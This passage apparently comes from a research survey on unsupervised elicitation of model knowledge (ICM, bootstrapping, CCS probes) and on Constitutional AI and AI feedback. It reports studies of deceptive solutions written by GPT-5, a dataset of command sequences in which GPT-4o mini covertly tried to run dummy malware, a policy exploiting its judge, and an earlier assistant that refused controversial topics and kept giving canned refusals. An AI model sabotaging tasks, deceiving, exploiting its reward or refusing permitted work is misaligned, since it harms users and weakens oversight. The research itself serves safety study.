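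A fourth task tested whether ICM could bring out an ability that people lack. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which one the man wrote. Five annotators with extensive experience of reading and writing managed 60 percent on 100 test pairs. Using ICM labels, the model reached 79.7 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for golden labels. (Wen and colleagues stress that they chose the task to measure what a base model already knows, not to make models better at it.)

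The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. To check that no correct labels had leaked in, they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether Llama's pretraining data might have included the benchmarks. One of their arguments against this is that Llama's accuracy without any examples was close to chance. This is weak evidence, since ICM is supposed to work because a model can perform at chance even when it has learned the answers. They also rewrote GSM8K and TruthfulQA as true-or-false tasks, which would make memorised text less useful.

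The researchers also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. Models given these as examples in the prompt did substantially worse than with the ICM labels. Errors consistent with the model's own understanding of the task apparently do less damage than random ones.

Without the logical rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is responsible for most of the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse.

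### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Labelling a few thousand short benchmark examples is very different from training a commercial assistant, so in the revised paper Wen and colleagues applied the fine-tuning version of ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model had learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, scored both assistants.

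The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained on ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

Tests of the reward models themselves gave similar results. In RewardBench, a reward model has to pick the response known to be better from each pair. ICM reward models trained on 5,000 examples scored 69 percent when built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 percent when built on Claude 4 Sonnet. The Haiku version slightly outperformed one trained on 5,000 human labels, but the Sonnet version did worse than its human-labelled counterpart. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one of them about mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent.

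In this comparison, the human labels were more useful to the stronger model, although one might expect ICM to overtake them as models improve if it only has to draw out what a model knows. Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's shortfall to the limits of what Claude 4 Sonnet already knew, and still expect ICM to win on tasks where future models are much better than people. ICM looks better where human labels are scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat 512 human labels by 15.2 percent on Haiku and by 6 percent on Sonnet, though it also had about ten times as many examples.

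The 2025 version of the paper reported a clearer win with a smaller model. Its assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained for 20,000 episodes, won 60 percent of comparisons against one trained with human labels. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, won 92 percent of its comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant.

Both versions used a reward model to judge which assistant was better, and a reward model from the same model family may share the preferences that ICM drew out. The results show that ICM can supply a usable reward for a long training run, but they are much weaker evidence that users got what they wanted.

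### Taking the method apart

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM made it accurate. They tried much simpler methods that never calculate mutual predictability, using the same datasets and similar settings. They reported each result as a share of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples or training and its accuracy with golden labels.

The simplest method gives the model examples with random labels. These examples still show the model what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its result with correctly labelled examples. Random labels helped less on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent with correct labels.

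Most of the remaining gap closed with bootstrapping, in which the model's own predictions become the examples for its next round of predictions:

1. The model labels a random subset of the training data without any examples.
2. The researchers put eight of these predictions into the prompt, half "True" and half "False", and the model labels a new subset.
3. The new predictions become the examples for a final round, with 128 of them in the prompt, or 32 if the aim is to produce labels for fine-tuning.

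In the most effective version, the researchers also made the predictions obey the logical rules after each round. For example, they compared the model's confidence in "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", kept the claim with the higher confidence, and labelled the other false.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered with examples in the prompt | Share recovered with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
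| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Selecting only the most confident predictions made little difference after the first round, although it might have let the model learn from easy cases before hard ones. On Alpaca and GSM8K, the researchers came close to golden labels even without bootstrapping. They applied the logical rules to the model's first guesses and fine-tuned on the resulting labels.

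They also found a flaw in the original prompts, which ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so after a separate space the model tends to predict a number. For example, it began to complete "The capital of France is " with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. The original baselines, and perhaps the original ICM results, may therefore have been too low.

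On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent accuracy without any examples, a large correction to the original figure of about 65 percent. With golden labels, they measured about 78 percent instead of 80. The model therefore had most of its advantage over people without being given any examples.

Coherence may still matter. A model that labels new examples by following its earlier labels will tend to produce labels that predict one another, so bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without measuring it. But the experiments do show that a compute-intensive search for the maximum is largely unnecessary on these datasets. In the comments on a forum post by Wen and colleagues, Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, had first reported striking results from a probe built on the same idea, then later added that he had become more sceptical that mutual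 predictability was essential. The probe turned out to perform about as well as CCS.

### Failed reproductions, cost and leaked labels

Shrivastava and colleagues then tried ICM itself, using the code its inventors had released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell sharply to about 46 percent before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65 percent, then drifted down to about 60. ICM's inventors confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other people had reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues. Stopping the search at peak accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because no one can identify the peak without correct labels.

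The search is also slow. Wen and colleagues report that it needs 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per label, depending on the task. Each iteration recalculates mutual predictability by running the model once for every example already labelled. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs, or some 33,000 for 256 examples and more than 3 million for the 2,560 in the GSM8K training set. With Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end processors, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping, whose computation grows in proportion to n, labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their later tests.

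The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. In a summary for Anthropic's website, Wen and colleagues say the logical rule for this dataset is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used in the experiments required two answers to a question to receive the same label if their golden labels agreed, and opposite labels if they did not.

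One question, for example, is about the biggest European city that does not host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, so under the rule the search treats them as either all true or all false. A model that has learned that the British government sits in London can then label Saint Petersburg correctly, even if it has learned nothing about that city. The four answers also exclude one another, so "all true" already looks implausible.

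Wen and colleagues deleted the labels from the data in one of their checks, but that would not have removed this leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together. It is unclear how much the leak contributed. Accuracy dropped moderately when they removed the rule altogether, which suggests that the leak was not responsible for most of it, but a result within about one point of golden labels could easily depend on the leak.

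The size of the training set also matters. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, performance with golden labels rose by roughly 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less, in most cases not at all, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent within two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still did not help. The team did not test ICM at this size, which would have been extremely expensive.

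Their explanation is that training on a small set mostly teaches a model which of its existing abilities to use, while training on a large one also teaches it something new. If that is right, matching golden labels on 2,000 examples is a fairly low bar, because a model learns little that is new from so few labels.

### Which of the original claims stand

The claim that a base model's labels for a few thousand examples are nearly as useful as a benchmark's own answers has held up, at least for GSM8K and Alpaca. Methods that need less compute reproduce the result, which makes the claim about base models more credible but means ICM deserves less credit for it. The claim still needs to be retested on TruthfulQA with a rule that does not depend on the answers.

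Two later studies used ICM successfully, so it would go too far to call the method itself irreproducible. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who did not work on the original study, applied it to everyday moral judgments with four open models. The labels agreed with those of crowdworkers at least 81 percent of the time on a sample of 2,024 judgments, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on the human labels. ICM was much weaker at judging which of two experiences is more pleasant. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52 to 60 percent on that task, compared with 65 to 86 percent on common-sense cases of right and wrong.

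Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the views of particular groups, such as people in Nigeria or Republicans in the United States. They gave the labels to a chat model as examples and tested it on new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM labels and golden labels gave almost the same accuracy: 71.7 versus 71.2 percent on an international opinion survey, 81.9 versus 81.0 percent on an American one, and 78.7 versus 79.2 percent on preferences between answer styles. Feng also worked on the original paper.

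They held ICM's main settings fixed, but repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. This may explain some of the difference from the failed reproductions, though they warn that the method is sensitive to its settings and that other kinds of data may need different ones. On OLMo-3-7B, a smaller model, the ICM examples made performance worse on three of four datasets.

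Their study also offers the best evidence that coherence itself is useful. They randomly altered the ICM labels, keeping their accuracy the same but making them less predictable from one another. On both surveys, the chat model's accuracy then fell by about eight points. This agrees with the similar experiment in the original paper and suggests that Wen and colleagues were right about what makes a set of labels effective, even if their search is an inefficient way to find one.

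The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim about superhuman ability. A base model is better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, but ICM scores only a few points higher than a well-formed prompt. Every task in these studies had answers that people could look up or vote on. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the same techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of much more powerful models, since a false belief that many people share could be just as coherent as the truth.

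ICM has not made human labels unnecessary for training leading models. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant did well on average without them, but it was weak in mathematics and coding, where human labels were still useful. A few labels can also help a great deal if they are given for the right questions. Mahbub and colleagues supplied the real survey answers to four of the questions on which the model was least sure what Nigerians would say, then ran the search again. Accuracy on Nigerian opinions rose by about 33 points, to 70 percent. With four questions chosen at random, it reached only 42 percent.

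Those survey results also show how much the method depends on its prompt. The same search recovers correct solutions when the prompt is about correctness and Nigerian or Republican opinions when the prompt is about those. Coherence can make a model apply one concept consistently, but it doesn't guarantee that the model applies the concept the prompt's writer intended.

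## Checking that coherent labels follow the intended concept

When a base model labels 2,000 examples coherently, it has applied some rule to them, and anyone who trains on the labels needs to know which rule. There is a theoretical reason to expect the intended rule fairly often, but on some datasets the model applies the wrong one, and those cases suggest how to check.

### Where the supervision comes from

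The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) starts from a list of questions with one answer to each. The coherence of the list is

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where aᵢ is the answer to question i, and p is the probability that a base model gives to it after reading the earlier answers. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability, the probability of all the answers together. In ICM, each label's probability depends on all the other labels, not only the earlier ones, so the theory describes a close relative of ICM. Bootstrapping approximates the same search.

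The paper illustrates coherence with an example about sauces. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent is split evenly among four pairs without mayonnaise, one of which is mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. For burgers alone, mustard (35 percent) is more likely than mayonnaise (30 percent). But the most probable pair is mayonnaise on both, with χ = log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

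Mayonnaise twice is the pair most likely to be entirely right, but on average it gets only 30 percent of the answers right, while mustard and ketchup gets 35 percent. So the most coherent answers are not always the most accurate, even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

Coherence is also a measure of length. An ideal code built from the model's probabilities needs −χ bits to describe a list of answers, here 1.74 or 2.51, so the most coherent list has the shortest description. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions, a technique called regularisation, because a complicated rule can fit a few labelled examples by memorising them and then fail on everything else. With N labelled examples, the theory gives each list the score

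accuracy on the labelled examples − √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L = −χ is the length in bits. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the labelled ones by no more than the square root. For example, with 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.01, a list that takes 100 bits to describe has a penalty of 0.32, or 32 percentage points. At 1,000 bits the penalty is just over 1, and the guarantee is empty.

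The length depends on whose probabilities the code uses, and this is how supervision gets into a method that has no labels:

1. People write an enormous amount of text, much of it accurate.
2. Pretraining turns the regularities in that text into probabilities.
3. Under those probabilities, answers that belong together in the text have a short joint description.
4. The search finds a list with a short description.

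Nobody labels data for the task, but the first step contains a vast number of human judgments. The second step produces a distribution that the paper calls the prior.

### What the theorem promises

The main result, Theorem 5.5, is about which prior to use. If D is the distribution that the correct answers come from and P is the prior, the theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy of the form

(terms that do not depend on P) − c · KL(D‖P)

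where c is positive. KL(D‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from D with a code designed for P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the bound is highest for the prior closest to D. The researchers argue that in practice this is a pretrained model, because developers train it on the largest available sample. That last step is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

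The theorem also assumes that δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. For a description of 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be about 1,000. Another term in the bound, −√(2·log₂(1/δ)/N), would then subtract at least 100 percentage points if there were 2,000 or fewer labelled examples. The researchers warn that a method can have the best worst-case bound and still do worse than other methods on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

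More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover the purely unsupervised case, which matters most for replacing human labels. It applies to learning from some labelled examples plus many unlabelled ones, and its formula divides by N, the number of labelled examples. ICM and bootstrapping have no labelled examples of the task, so N is zero. For this case the paper has only Conjecture 5.9, which states that maximising coherence alone, with a pretrained model as the prior, is equivalent to maximising the score above, because the pretraining examples have already shaped the prior. This should hold when the number of unlabelled questions is in the right proportion to the number of relevant pretraining examples. The researchers describe their argument for the conjecture as heuristic, and it uses two approximations they have not proved.

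Neither result helps where the prior is wrong. In reply to the objection that a coherent conspiracy theory might win, the paper points out that a pretrained model gives low probability to answers that contradict most of what it has read. But it accepts that the true answers must be more coherent under the prior than an average list of answers drawn from it. Otherwise the search may settle on coherent but false answers. This could happen with popular misconceptions and with questions at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little relevant text. The paper also notes that accuracy can suffer without limit when the unlabelled questions have almost nothing in common with the examples behind the prior.

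Their experiments, which they call preliminary, include one encouraging result. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time. But the honest solutions gained more probability when it read each group together, perhaps because lies told separately fit together badly. GPT-5 had been instructed to deceive, however, and the researchers do not know whether this measure would detect a model that had learned to deceive in training.

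Another experiment shows coherence settling on something nobody wanted. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, then rewrote its answers over 2,048 rounds, each time after reading its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis contained the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, and so easier to predict from one another. (This was the clearest of three set-ups; the other two pointed the same way less consistently.)

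### A preference the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and that poem counted as the better one. The prompt asked which poem was better and did not mention the sun. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

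The failure is unsurprising, because nothing in the prompt or the poems indicated a preference for poems that mention the sun. Llama can find the word "sun", but it does not judge poems by it, so labels that follow this preference are no more probable than many others. Wen and colleagues say that the preference is not salient, meaning that the model does not readily pick it out as the feature that organises the examples.

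A model may be unable to detect a wish that is obvious to the person who has it. Wen and colleagues think that even if someone writes the wish down as a principle, people still have to check that the model interprets it as intended.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

In the poem test, the prompt left out what the person wanted. Canavan and colleagues studied what happens when the prompt states the goal clearly but the examples also contain a distraction. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

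They tested bootstrapping, CCS and a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the two members of a contrast pair differ most. They compared these with simple baselines, such as prompts with randomly labelled examples, and with prompts and probes that used golden labels. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. As in earlier tests of CCS, they used labels to choose the layer and, for the unsupervised probes, the direction that meant "true", so their results somewhat overstate the probes' performance.

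Their first dataset paired a correct solution to a GSM8K problem with an incorrect one, and the 8B model had to say which was more correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing its tense left most within 2. None of the three distractions indicated the right answer, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how salient the distraction is. Cluster normalisation, the earlier remedy for distracting features, did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's answer.

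The other two tests used distractions that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two sets of labels were uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

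The same thing happened with comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every unsupervised method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

These failures are more worrying than the one with the poems, because the prompt named the right concept and the model probably had that concept. They also fit the view of Farquhar and colleagues that unsupervised methods pick up whatever is most prominent, and they extend that view from artificial insertions to ordinary political statements.

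### Rare cases and questions without an answer

The benchmarks for these methods usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims. But someone looking for malicious code would start with a collection that is almost entirely harmless, and would not know exactly how much of it is malicious.

CCS is likely to have trouble if every claim in its training set is true, because every "Yes" text is then true and every "No" text is false. CCS subtracts each group's average activations from that group, which removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".

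On GSM8K, this prediction held in only one of two cases. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were incorrect. The argument behind the prediction applies to both cases. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

The more realistic test, Ctrl-Z, used sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini had written most of them, either while doing an assigned task honestly or while secretly trying to download and run dummy malware. In the training sets, 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

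When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used the training set scored above 0.75. Results were already poor with a balanced set. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to salient features such as answer length. Even these scores may be slightly inflated, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score higher by recognising that model's style.

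Canavan and colleagues suggest a possible fix, which is to make rough guesses about the labels first and then use those guesses to pick a more balanced training set. They warn, however, that the guesses could themselves follow the wrong feature.

Another problem is that some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. A good method should then give a score in the middle. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be the case, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They used the 70B model and measured

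relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var is the variance, G is the set of scores on GSM8K and X is an equal mixture of the scores on both kinds of claim. Suppose a method gives +1 to correct solutions and −1 to an equal number of incorrect ones. If it gives 0 to every political claim, Var(G) is 1, Var(X) is 0.5 and the relative confidence is 100 percent. If it gives +1 to half of the political claims and −1 to the rest, Var(X) is 1 and the relative confidence is 50 percent.

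Every method that didn't use golden labels for the task scored below 60 percent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on GSM8K. CCS learned to tell mathematics from politics, which reflects the artificial mixture of the two more than confidence. Canavan and colleagues report in a forum post that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This failure is more serious because those labels, used as a reward, would train a political position into the model with the same apparent confidence as arithmetic.

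### Using easy questions to choose the concept

A few reliable labels could point a model to the right feature when it might otherwise organise the examples by the wrong one. In easy-to-hard generalisation, researchers train a model or a probe on labels that people gave to questions they could answer with certainty, then apply it to questions that people can't answer. Mallen and colleagues did this with probes, which they trained on easy questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones.

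Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Hase and others found training on easy data to be almost as good for hard test questions as training on hard data. Another 2024 study, by Sun and others, found that reward models could generalize from easy to hard problems even where models trained to write the answers might not.

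Kordi and colleagues tested it in finer steps. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. Each benchmark was divided into ten difficulty levels, and seven models were fine-tuned on one level at a time and tested on the others. The benefit of training shrank as the gap between the training and test levels widened, and sometimes a model ended up less accurate than before training.

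Their difficulty scores also had little to do with what people find hard. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a harder set of problems. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rank the questions identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) So the questions that people can label with certainty are not necessarily easy for the model, and they may differ a lot from the questions that matter. However, this study fine-tuned chat models to give answers, and a probe that only has to find an existing representation of truth might generalize better.

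Canavan and colleagues trained such a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its training did not use the unlabelled sets, so their balance could not affect it. On the computer commands, it scored 0.87 with the 70B model, by far the best result with mostly safe data. With the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced set. On LIAR it followed political leaning, as nearly all the other methods did, so truth labels for one kind of statement evidently did not stop the probe from picking up a different feature on another kind.

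The researchers also combined the two approaches in one probe, which minimised the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the unlabelled data would reveal the candidate concepts and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. On LIAR, the probe still followed political leaning. On the computer commands with mostly safe data, it scored no higher than 0.75, which for the 70B model was worse than using the easy labels alone.

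They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components, in case one of the features was truth. In one version, each probe voted for or against according to whether it agreed with the others. In another, probes that did better on the easy questions got more weight. The PCA ensembles followed accuracy on LIAR but failed on the news comments. No method did well throughout, and without labels nobody could have known in advance which of the two datasets the PCA ensembles would suit.

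### A procedure for testing a set of labels

The designs of these datasets can serve as a routine check before anyone trains on labels that a model has produced.

1. **Separate the intended concept from its rivals.** List features that the model might follow instead, such as political leaning, length or an expert's opinion. Then build a test set in which each rival is independent of the right answer. For political claims, that could mean 50 each of true and left-leaning, true and right-leaning, false and left-leaning, and false and right-leaning. Labels that only follow political leaning will be right on exactly half of the 200. If 90 percent of the true claims leaned left and 90 percent of the false ones leaned right, the same labels would score 90 percent and look excellent.
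2. **Change the prompt and keep the examples.** On those 200 claims, correct labels for "factually correct" and for "left-wing" should agree about half the time. If they agree much more often, the prompt has too little influence. Another version is to add a professor's randomly chosen answer to each prompt and count how many labels change. This needs no correct labels, so it also works on the real data.
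3. **Vary the balance.** Run the method on training sets with 50, 90, 99 and 100 percent of one class, and test it on a set that contains plenty of both. Plain accuracy on the original mixture would be misleading, because a method that calls everything safe is right 99 percent of the time when 99 percent of the examples are safe.
4. **Add questions that have no answer.** Compare the scores on these with the scores on ordinary questions. If they are just as extreme, a high score can't serve as a reason to keep a label.
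5. **Compare with a small set of trusted labels.** These should come from a random sample of the real data, with careful work by people who have the time and expertise. If the method agrees with 80 of 100 such labels, its true accuracy is probably between about 72 and 88 percent, which is enough to detect a method that has followed the wrong feature completely. For rare cases, a random sample is not enough. If 1 percent of sequences are malicious, there is a 37 percent chance that a sample of 100 contains none, so someone has to plant known examples.

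A plain prompt and a prompt with randomly labelled examples are also worth running on the same tests. On LIAR, a sophisticated method could produce coherent labels that followed the wrong feature, just as a simple prompt would.

### Why failures stay silent

In ordinary machine learning, researchers can identify a bad method by its performance on a test set. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where no reliably labelled test set exists, because people who could label the test data reliably could also label some training data. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has a set of known cases on which to test such a detector, and they warn that an inadequate one could go unrecognised until it fails catastrophically.

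The problem also doesn't show up in the method's own metrics. If the labels on LIAR follow political leaning rather than truth, each label may still be easy to predict from the others, so mutual predictability can be high. A claim and its negation can still get opposite labels, so the CCS loss can be low. A reward model trained on these labels could then reproduce them accurately on new examples, which would look like further evidence that the labels are right.

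The same numbers also don't show when to stop, which was already a problem in the failed reproductions of ICM. In one experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Llama 3.2 1B revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems over 40 rounds. Average accuracy across runs rose from 25 to 36 percent by the end, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46 percent.

Trusted labels help most where people can check the work, and the method may behave differently where they can't. Tests with planted distractions help with some of those harder cases, but only for rival concepts that someone thought to test. A method could ignore the professor, handle political claims correctly and still follow a feature of the hard examples that no one has noticed.

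## Having the model critique and rank answers under written principles

A coherent set of labels can reflect the wrong concept, so a developer may prefer to write down the intended one and have the model judge answers by it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this approach at Anthropic to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. The model criticised, rewrote and compared answers using a short list of principles, called a constitution, and nobody labelled which answers were harmful. Training on a model's comparisons instead of people's is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

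### One request through every step

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. In their main example, someone asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The model recommends an app (a made-up one) that will log in to the neighbour's network.
2. An instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
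3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The model critiques and revises three more times, each time under a principle picked at random from a list of 16.
5. The researchers attach the revised answers to the original request, leave out the critiques, and fine-tune a base model on the result. They mix in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
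6. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the wifi request. A separate model, usually a base model, reads both along with a principle from another list of 16. One of these asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The separate model then has to name answer A or answer B.
7. The comparisons train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in ordinary RLHF.

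The comparison in step 6 also measures how strongly the model prefers one answer. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.24 and "B" a probability of 0.06, with the rest on other words. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model matches 0.8 under the usual formula, σ(r(A) − r(B)), when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A weaker preference would lead to a smaller difference in reward.

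In one variant, the model wrote out its reasoning before comparing the two answers. It usually ended by naming the better one, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6 between the answers, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the score difference at about 0.41.

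### The labels that stayed human

The model supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm, but people made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness that the reward model also learned from. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and the model that wrote the first answers had been trained to be helpful using human feedback. The experiment therefore replaced human judgment about harm, where a general rule covers many cases, but kept it for helpfulness, which depends more on what the person asking intended.

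Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was not quite fair, because the evaluators were told to prefer, between two harmless answers, the one that explained its objection over the one that dodged the question. The human labels on harm came from an earlier project without that instruction, in which crowdworkers had tended to reward evasion.

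That earlier project shows how approval can diverge from what a developer wants. Its assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic would have needed new labels to correct this with human feedback, but with a constitution it could edit a sentence and have the model relabel everything.

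The new assistant had its own bad habits. With too much training it became harsh toward people who sent provocative requests, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though they judged this only by reading samples. (A policy that has found a phrase its judge likes is a mild case of a policy exploiting its judge.)

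Two other findings raise doubts about how much the written principles and critiques contributed. Changing the number of principles did not significantly affect the revisions' harmlessness scores, which came from a reward model trained on human labels. In large models, revisions written without a critique scored almost as well as those written after one. The critiques often contained inaccurate or exaggerated complaints, but the revisions were generally better than the original answers.

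### AI feedback against human feedback

Bai and colleagues mixed human and model labels, so they could not tell how well one would replace the other. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using summaries of Reddit posts and helpful and harmless dialogue. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, and a much larger one, PaLM 2 L, did the labelling. The labeller read a text and two responses, could reason about them in writing, and then assigned probabilities to "1" and "2" as the number of the better response.

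Models tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If the labeller gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first, response A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. These average to 0.5, so the bias cancels and the reward model learns no preference from the pair.

One reward model was trained on AI-generated labels and another of the same size was trained on human labels. Human evaluators then ranked responses from the resulting policies against responses from the starting model, which had only undergone supervised fine-tuning.

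| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Feedback from a labeller the size of the policy preferred to the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from a small model preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

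For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately. They judged 88 percent of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76 percent after training on human feedback and 64 percent before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

These figures measure approval, so they show that a model can stand in for the people whose approval RLHF normally collects, but not that either kind of feedback produced summaries that were useful to the reader. The researchers noticed that policies trained on human feedback sometimes added plausible details that were not in the post, such as the author's age, in cases where policies trained on AI feedback did not. But when annotators compared 70 summaries of each kind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference was not statistically significant.

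The last two rows of the table give the most direct evidence on whether a model's own judgment can improve it. In the first, a small PaLM 2 model labelled summaries for a policy of the same size. It agreed with human preferences only 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the large labeller, yet evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting model almost as often as they preferred the policy trained with the large labeller. Apparently a judge can disagree with people more than a third of the time and still improve a policy in their eyes, presumably because many of its errors cancel out.

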